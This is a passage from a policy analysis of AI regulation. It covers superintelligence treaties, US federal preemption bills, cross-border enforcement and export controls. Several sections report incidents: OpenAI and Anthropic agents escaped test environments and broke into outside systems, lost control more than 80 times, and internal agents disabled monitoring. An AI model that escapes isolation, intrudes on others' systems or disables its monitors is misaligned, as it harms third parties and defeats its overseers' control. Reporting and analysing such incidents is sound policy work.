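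Sharing incident reports may be the most practical part of the call. Britain, the EU and others could agree to exchange the confidential reports they receive from developers, and countries such as Chile could join them. If only members saw the reports, a country that left would lose valuable information, whereas a pooled market gives members an incentive to leave. American states might refuse to take part, and developers would worry about leaks, but the group could begin without the support of either.

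### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI propose a far more demanding coalition, because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction or let one country dominate the world permanently. If they are right, middle powers would gain nothing from secure access to the models that led to superintelligence. The coalition would aim to make every country, including the United States and China, join a system for verifying that nobody was building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, sets out one such system.

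The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both tests. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country crossed agreed limits on dangerous research, members would respond together, moving from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

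The plan includes some sensible safeguards against members leaving. Early signatories would not carry a heavy burden while the group was small, and the fixed penalties would spread any retaliation among all the members. As the coalition grew, countries outside it would lose more trade, which would give them a stronger reason to join. MIRI also argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A coalition of middle powers would have many of the factories, but American companies design the leading chips and own the largest cloud services.

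Leaving the coalition would still be very attractive. Once the treaty took effect, the hospital in Santiago could lose its record-summarising tool, because the model comes from a country outside the coalition. If Chile left, it would probably get the tool back, escape American retaliation and receive whatever else Washington offered. American offers would also improve as the coalition became more effective, because the United States would have more to gain by breaking it up.

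Supporters have suggested heavy penalties for members that leave. They also hope that leaders who expect superintelligence to end their countries' independence would be hard to bribe. That might be true of one government, but its successor could see the danger differently, and the coalition would need enough governments to keep believing in the danger through several elections.

The proposal acknowledges that the plan may fail if the coalition forms too late. A superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might put up with years of isolation in the hope of total victory. The coalition would then have to back down or consider using force against a country with nuclear weapons.

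## Can the law separate development from use?

Most of these positions assume that a law can separate development from use. In the United States, the Trump administration and some members of Congress want a statute that would have the federal government decide how companies may build AI models and let the states regulate only how people use them. House sponsors have drawn the line between federal and state power in three different ways since June 2026.

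### From executive order to bill

In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that a Republican bill on frontier developers was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

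The executive order targeted state AI laws in general, but the framework that the White House sent to Congress on 20 March singled out development. It described AI development as inherently an "interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. States would keep their usual powers over child protection, fraud, consumer protection, zoning and their own use of AI.

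Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included a similar division in the draft Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June. Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, the federal government would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and audits much like those in the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Obernolte's office, states would have kept laws that apply to everyone, common law remedies such as negligence claims, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

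The draft defines development as whatever a developer does with a model, or directs others to do, before the model is deployed (quoted in Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Examples include choosing the aims of training, training or fine-tuning the model, testing it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills because the whole package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 23 July, they introduced the safety provisions as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which drops the general ban on state development laws. It would instead stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. This ban has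 no three-year limit.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Later that month Trahan published a summary of a revised bill whose federal rules would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead alone. Neither version had become law by the start of December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

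### Arguments for and against a national rule

Obernolte and Trahan, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Representative Erin Houchin, another supporter, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that fifty different laws could make the country fall behind China.

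The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about adoption.

The association's examples of conflicting laws also concern use more than development. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the association, complained at a debate on 1 December about states that make online services check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. Section 121 would probably have left such laws in force. It would have overridden the three state laws on frontier developers, but those hardly conflict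 with one another.

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives a better reason for federal control, which is that states lack the staff and powers to regulate well. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards for their work. In California, xAI now meets the law with a short, general safety framework, and the state cannot make it publish more. Federal regulators could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

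The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The first order could last no more than 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. None of the three state laws gives officials that power. Bullock thinks Congress needs to create a proper procedure because the government had to improvise in June, when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models.

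Even so, Bullock judged that the June draft would do more harm than good. As AI becomes more dangerous, states will probably want to pass stricter laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and Section 121 would have blocked them in advance. Doug Fiefia, the author of the Utah bill, told the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who warned that technology companies would use the ban in court to challenge other state laws.

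The objection is persuasive because three states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none. Trahan's floor would largely answer it, since states could still respond to a new danger. But companies might then face the differing state rules they want Congress to remove, and a court would have to decide when one rule is "more protective" than another. For example, one state might require faster incident reports while another requires more detailed ones.

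### The constitutional argument

The framework's word "interstate" refers to Congress's power under the US Constitution to regulate commerce among the states. Congress could almost certainly use this power to take over the regulation of AI development, because developers sell their models nationwide. It is less clear whether the Constitution bars states from regulating development before Congress acts.

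Courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere with interstate commerce even when no federal statute forbids them, mainly when a state favours its own businesses. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the ban affected farmers elsewhere. A New York law that changes how a Californian company trains its models affects another state in much the same way. AI's interstate nature is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but on its own it probably would not persuade a court to strike down New York's law.

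The president cannot fill the gap by order. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act where the two conflicted. The group replied that the commission has no power to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers both objections. An agency can override state law through regulations if Congress has given it the authority, but not through a policy statement, which is not a regulation.

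No court has settled this question. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026 before any judge ruled.

### Four hard cases

The June draft separated development from use mainly by whether an activity came before or after deployment. The FRONTIER Act separates federal from state authority by subject. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that many state laws don't fall clearly on either side, because they give duties to both developers and deployers, or require paperwork before deployment for a system an employer will use later.

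**A deployer that fine-tunes a model.** Suppose a software firm in Ohio fine-tunes a Californian model on patients' records, and Ohio requires the firm to test the result for invented drug doses before selling it. Under the June draft, fine-tuning and testing before deployment both count as development, so the firm could argue that Ohio's rule is invalid. Ohio could reply that all of the firm's work came after deployment, because the Californian company had put the model on sale months earlier. The draft's definition of development doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned version is a new model. The EU has a clearer threshold, which is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute.

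The FRONTIER Act treats anyone who trains or owns a model as a developer unless the company is "solely a deployer". The Ohio firm would probably count as a developer, but Ohio could keep its rule because wrong doses are not a catastrophic risk. This is less certain because the clause protecting state rules on use applies only if the state puts no substantive duties on developers over training or release. A company might argue from this that states cannot regulate training at all. The more natural reading is that the clause limits an exception and the ban still covers only its three subjects.

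**A condition that a company can meet only by retraining.** Suppose the tool invents a dose in one of every 1,000 summaries, and a doctor's check catches nine out of ten of these errors. One wrong dose would remain in every 10,000 summaries:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

If Ohio set the limit at one in 10,000, the hospital could comply by having a doctor check every summary. At one in 100,000, that check would not be enough, and someone might have to retrain the model. By making the limit stricter, Ohio would have turned a rule on use into a rule on development. A better filter could make it a rule on use again without any change in the law.

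Bullock expects courts to look at what such a law does in practice, whatever a state calls it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. California won the later case about pig pens because Congress had not reserved that subject for federal law. Under Section 121, a court might well have treated Ohio's stricter limit like the pork ban.

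The phrase "specifically regulating" is new, so how courts will read it can only be predicted. It is narrower than "relating to", which appears in some federal laws and covers almost any connection with a subject. It is probably broader than "expressly regulates", which would catch only state laws that mention development. Bullock thinks courts might have struck down chatbot laws like Idaho's, which place duties on the companies that offer chatbots but may be impossible to obey without changing how the chatbots are trained. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem for children's chatbots by protecting state laws on harm to minors.

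If a developer publishes a model's weights, a stranger can fine-tune the model to produce sexual imagery of children. Texas bans developing AI systems with that intention. Bullock concludes that the June draft would almost certainly have overridden the ban, although Texas could still have prosecuted people for making or sharing the images. Texas would also have had trouble requiring the original developer to make its safeguards harder to remove, because that work happens before release.

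The FRONTIER Act would let Texas keep its ban, but it creates a different uncertainty, about whether a stranger who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Like the three state laws, the bill counts later fine-tuning towards a frontier model's training compute. If the original developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a stranger adds 10²¹, the altered model is still above the threshold, though the stranger added only one part in 200,000. A court would probably not treat the stranger as a frontier developer, but the bill could easily make that explicit. An emergency order against the original model could also cover later models built largely from its weights, though officials would have to find the people running them.

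**A duty to report incidents.** Under the June draft, a state could probably have required a developer to report a loss of control over a model already on sale, but not the theft of an unreleased model's weights. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding a duty to report either. The first two subjects it lists mention catastrophic risk, but the third begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which might cover a tool that repeatedly gave patients the wrong dose. A court could read those words more narrowly because the section's heading refers to frontier AI.

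The bill would let Ohio require its hospitals to report the same errors. But a hospital that knows which patient was harmed may not know why the model failed, while the developer may have seen the fault elsewhere. Splitting the reporting duty between two governments makes it harder for either to connect the harm with its cause.

### Harm before a model has customers

Separating development from use by time works even less well when a developer runs its own models. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's July test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Under Section 121, a state law on isolating such tests safely would have regulated development in the case of the unreleased model, but it might have regulated activity after deployment in the case of the released one.

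According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over some two and a half days. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, which Australia could not have prevented with a rule on how Australians use AI.

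Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

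Rules on customers' use could not have prevented any of these incidents, and a requirement to test models before release would not have been enough, because the tests caused the harm. A legislature that requires more tests of hacking ability should also specify how developers must isolate and monitor those tests. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let states set such rules, since they are not about disclosure, audits or reporting, but it would stop states from requiring developers to report failures of isolation.

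Developers also use models they haven't released. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A model that writes code for its successor is both in use and part of the successor's development. The June draft's separate rules on safety frameworks covered "internal deployment". If a court decided that "deployment" in Section 121 also included internal use, states could regulate a model as soon as its developer started using it. If the court decided that the word meant release, states would have to wait until the developer offered the model to others. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers avoid this problem by naming development, deployment and internal use separately.

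### California's lawsuit

California's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws that are much older than frontier AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers the public, that its risks outweigh its social value, and that OpenAI misled people about how safely it worked. The state also claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

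The state wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court could count violations differently, but at anything like that total the order would matter far more to OpenAI than the fine.

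Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would still allow a suit like this, because nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to every kind of business. A judge could therefore control how OpenAI tests its models even if Congress had barred California from passing a statute on testing. General law can reach some development as well as use, but usually only after something has gone wrong, and a judge has less technical help than a specialist regulator.

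### Harm that depends on the user

At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. According to the Associated Press, they allege that ChatGPT has hurt children, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. These are allegations too, but they describe graver injuries to people than the break-in at Hugging Face. The harm also depends heavily on the user, since an answer that a healthy adult ignores may be disastrous for a lonely teenager or someone with paranoid delusions.

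That supports rules on age checks, warnings and help for people in crisis, which states can enforce against a service without inspecting how the model was trained. But the plaintiffs in the same lawsuits also complain that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI may have to retrain the model to change that, so even a harm that depends on the user may have to be fixed in development.

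A legislature can still decide which company has a duty and when the duty begins, as the EU does with its compute threshold for firms that modify models. But it cannot stop a duty at one stage from affecting another stage. The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects is easier to apply than the June draft's dividing point, but Congress would have to update the list as new dangers appeared.

If Congress passes either version, the first court cases will show how much authority the states have kept, but not whether rules on use are enough to keep people safe. To find that out, regulators would need a record of serious incidents that included when each harm began and what stopped it from happening again: retraining, a filter, better isolation of tests, or a change in the customer's procedures. Governments could concentrate on use if customers could have prevented most of the harm, but rules on use would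 leave most of the danger in place if the developer usually had to fix the problem. The reports that developers must file under the state frontier laws cannot yet provide this record, because they are confidential and leave out most harm to individual users.

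## Can a government enforce its rules on a developer abroad?

American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines, so a British or Chilean regulator has to seize any money an American developer keeps in Britain or Chile, or block its product there. How well regulators have enforced their rules has depended heavily on whether the company had offices in the country, had only users there, or had published a model anyone could download.

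### Companies with local offices and revenue

Elon Musk's social network X has a subsidiary in Dublin and sells advertising across Europe. It also includes Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days:

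1.8 million ÷ 9 = 200,000 a day

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Mann (2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess risks before making a significant change, and to take down illegal content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

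X soon stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, but nine months later Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law. Before finding that it did, Ofcom must publish a provisional view and hear X's reply. In the meantime, Ofcom has obtained other changes. X closed a gap that let accounts see pornography without proving their age. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance* also reports that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has barred users in Britain from generating, viewing or sharing pornography on the separate Grok chatbot, though this restriction doesn't protect users in Chile.

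The British law also misses some AI products. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the law does not cover a chatbot that interacts with each user separately, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. Such a chatbot could still give dangerous medical advice.

The European Commission opened its own Grok investigation in late January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before over misleading blue ticks, poor information about advertisers and restricted access for researchers. In July it approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's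 *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Grok investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle asks what regulators could achieve against more contested content if they cannot enforce the law in a case about child abuse images.

X changed its product before either regulator had punished it for anything Grok did. The regulators weren't solely responsible for the change, because X was also under public pressure and two Asian governments had blocked Grok. Both laws regulate platforms, so neither gives officials general authority over how SpaceXAI trains its models.

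### The planned EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and many customers in Europe, so the European Commission could probably collect a fine from either. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both in December 2026, though the decision may slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The investigations would concern the summer's incidents in which the companies' models broke into outside systems during tests.

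The companies cooperated at first. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the companies told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission had asked how many incidents there were, which affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since.

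The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing. In the wording that Apollo Research quotes, the exemption lasts until a model reaches the market or goes into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law never anticipated agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an agent into service because it escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

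Four supporters of the Act in the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on it, agree with Scannell about the text. They say that the Act does not cover research or testing and leaves Europeans exposed to "dangerous experiments". A Commission spokesman disputes this in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*.

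The virus comparison explains why the EU would want to act, but it does not change the wording of the exemption. A better argument for the Commission is that the exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, and one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was already on sale. OpenAI could reply that it had loosened the model's safeguards for the test, so the version that escaped was not the one it sold.

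The Commission could also punish a developer for poor risk assessment instead of for the break-in itself. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers' duties on systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. If that is right, a developer that sells a model in Europe is required to have assessed the danger of its own tests. People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg a similar account of the Commission's thinking.

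The Act is harder for the Commission to apply to the unreleased model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. She argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research argues that a developer puts a system into service when it starts using it internally. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced by AI Act Explorer, helps this argument because it keeps AI systems used to carry out research under the Act, unless they were built solely for scientific research. A model that writes code for OpenAI's engineers might therefore be covered even if a model that OpenAI is only testing is not.

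The Commission may have a simpler case over an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares says OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act required. A missing report is easier to prove than a careless assessment. But the AI Office could not impose fines in May, and OpenAI might rely on the research exemption here too.

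Officials would still have to choose a remedy that prevents the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company ordered to restrict a model could say it had shut that model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators consider limiting models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. To check that a company had complied, the AI Office would need engineers who understand how the company isolates its tests. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers began, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

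### Companies with only users in the country

OpenAI had no European office in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it under the GDPR to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine in court.

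DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. When the Garante asked in January 2025 what it did with Italians' data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones that already have it.

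South Korea had more success with the same app. After the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025. It appointed a local representative, revised its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in April. It later promised Italy's competition authority that it would warn users more clearly that the app's answers might be false. DeepSeek evidently wanted to keep its foreign users, even in Italy, where it had claimed not to do business.

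Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, while Ofcom was still deciding whether to open an investigation. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised better safeguards. Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again. Neither country had to collect money. X had started restricting the image feature before either block, so the blocks probably sped up its changes rather than caused them. The blocks stopped people from using Grok for harmless purposes, and anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, could get around them.

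Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, is not about AI but shows what happens when a company simply refuses. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine* (2025) reports that Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests for information, and added £100 a day for up to 60 days if it still did not answer:

£20,000 + 60 × £100 = £26,000

4chan's lawyers said it would not pay Ofcom's fine, and the company sued Ofcom in the United States. If a small AI developer with no British assets also refused to pay a fine, Ofcom could ask a court to block its site but would be unlikely to collect the money.

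Clearview AI had even less to lose in Britain than 4chan. The American company copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service to police forces and other government bodies outside Britain. In May 2022 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined it £7.5 million for collecting pictures of UK residents. The regulator also told Clearview to delete their data and stop collecting it, according to Pinsent Masons.

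Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction, partly because foreign governments used the service. The tribunal found that Clearview was within the territorial reach of the data protection rules but outside the subjects they cover, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. A higher tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026). Clearview then won permission to take the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, where the case remained in March 2026, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

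Nearly four years after the fine, the regulator had won a ruling but still had no final order. Even if it won the whole case, it would still have to find assets to seize. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators have fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million, and in 2024 the Dutch regulator said it was considering whether to hold the company's directors personally liable. Directors may travel to Europe or own property there, even if the company has no assets there.

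### Blocking, intermediaries and open weights

DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order. An Italian company could download them and keep using the model on its own machines, or rent access from an American cloud company. The Garante was concerned about the personal data that DeepSeek's app sent to China, and a copy running in Milan doesn't have to send any. But if the Garante had been concerned that R1 helped people make weapons, the order would not have removed that danger.

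A government can give orders to intermediaries, the businesses that connect local users to a company or model beyond the government's reach.

| Order | Effect on a foreign online service | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers block a site | Fast, but a VPN gets around it | Hides one download page and leaves existing copies alone |
| App stores remove an app | Stops most new installations | None on a model that people run themselves |
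| Banks and advertisers withdraw | Cuts income, if the service earns any locally | Little, because the download is free |
| Cloud companies stop hosting a model | Stops the service if it relies on those companies | Strong for models that need many chips, weak for small ones |
| Local resellers and business users stop supplying or using it | Ends most lawful business use | Strong, because they have premises and licences to lose |

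Britain already has some of these powers. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it. The court must find the order proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm, so Ofcom could not get one just because a company filed a form late.

Orders to cloud companies are more effective against large models than small ones. Hardly any private user owns enough chips to run Moonshot's Kimi K3, so most people who want to use it must rent chips or pay someone who has them. If a government stopped every cloud company on its territory from hosting K3, it would end most local use except through foreign services, which it could try to block. Mistral's Large 4 needs far fewer chips, and many smaller models run on a laptop without a cloud company.

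Orders to resellers are Chile's most dependable option. The software firm in Singapore would lose its Chilean hospital contracts if it kept a banned open-weight model in its tool, and a hospital could lose its licence. Like any rule on use, the order would not stop a criminal from running the model at home. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, in force since 2 December 2026, has the same limit.

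Regulators can also act before an investigation ends. In December 2025 the Commission opened a competition case against Meta over its decision to bar rival AI assistants from a WhatsApp tool for businesses. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* reports that the Commission was considering a temporary order, a power it had used only once before under EU competition law. Such orders suit AI because a model may be obsolete by the time officials reach a final decision.

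### Products that companies delay or withhold

If a government enforces strict rules, companies may offer its citizens less. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months later than in Britain and the United States, because Ireland's data regulator had wanted more information about privacy. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, and blamed a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. European iPhone users got them in spring 2025. Neither delay involved rules on frontier safety.

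Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle images as well as text because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. That September it published the weights of such models under a licence that gives people and companies based in the EU no right to use them. Careful European companies obeyed the licence, but Meta, like a regulator, could not stop anyone from copying the files.

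Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company delayed a release because of a law, because the product wasn't ready, or because it wants the law changed. The delays at Google and Apple lasted months and affected consumer products that people could do without. A hospital that lost a tool it already used would suffer more.

The US government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos abroad, so the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. A European official told AFP that this could happen again. Repealing the AI Act would not remove that risk.

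### American threats and American measures

President Trump has repeatedly threatened to retaliate for foreign technology rules. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The next month, when the EU fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. In December 2025, after the EU fined X, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets.

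The measures taken are fewer but real:

- In July 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Brazilian goods to 50 per cent. It cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies, as well as the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro.
- In December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine on X, it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, and four European campaigners.

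A threat can also work without being carried out. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax stood to cost American companies billions of dollars, so we can't infer from this case how hard the US government would fight a safety test.

None of these measures was a response to the AI Act, since the Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on developers in 2025. But Brazil's experience is a warning to Chile. Retaliation would hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI, and a small country could threaten less in return than the EU could. A ban on American visas harms the enforcing state much less than a tariff, though it may frighten individual officials.

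### Leicht's prediction

Largely because of these threats, Leicht predicts that the EU will not enforce its rules on frontier developers once the rules become a real burden. He expects the developers to respond to such a burden by enlisting the US administration. He thinks a change of president would not help much, because a Democratic administration would hardly encourage Europeans to regulate American AI companies either.

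The EU has been bolder than this suggests. It fined Google despite repeated American complaints, as SunStar's *EU probes Meta over AI access to WhatsApp* (2025) also records, and it opened the Grok investigation about a month after the visa bans. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the EU announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would continue this pattern.

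But most of this enforcement has been affordable for the companies. Google's fine, the largest, was about 1 per cent of its parent company's 2024 revenue, and X could restrict Grok's images without retraining a model. All of these cases also rest on older platform and competition laws. Leicht's prediction is about frontier developers, and the EU had not yet ordered one to do anything expensive. The European official who spoke to AFP acknowledged that it is difficult to confront American companies while Europe depends so heavily on their technology.

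Opening the investigations would therefore prove little. Leicht would look right if the Commission dropped them after an American threat, or closed them in return for promises to do what the companies were already doing. The evidence would count against him if the Commission ordered a developer to do something substantial, such as paying for outside inspection of its test environments or delaying a European release, and the developer obeyed while the EU withstood any retaliation. A fine would be weaker evidence against him, because a rich company can pay it, or appeal for years, without changing how it tests models.

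The companies might also win in court because of the research exemption. That would show that the law was badly worded, not that the EU had given in to Washington. Benifei and his three colleagues have asked the EU to close this gap in the law. Leicht would have a stronger case if the companies won and the EU then refused to close it because it feared American tariffs.

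## What does dependence on foreign models cost?

The US government can hurt other countries by cutting off their access to American models. Fear of this is a large part of the case for investing in domestic AI, negotiating tougher contracts and bargaining for access. A large cut-off has happened once, in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models for less than three weeks.

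### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could pay to use Fable, which had strict filters against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) give the main dates:

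- **12 June:** Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Unable to check nationality in real time, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.
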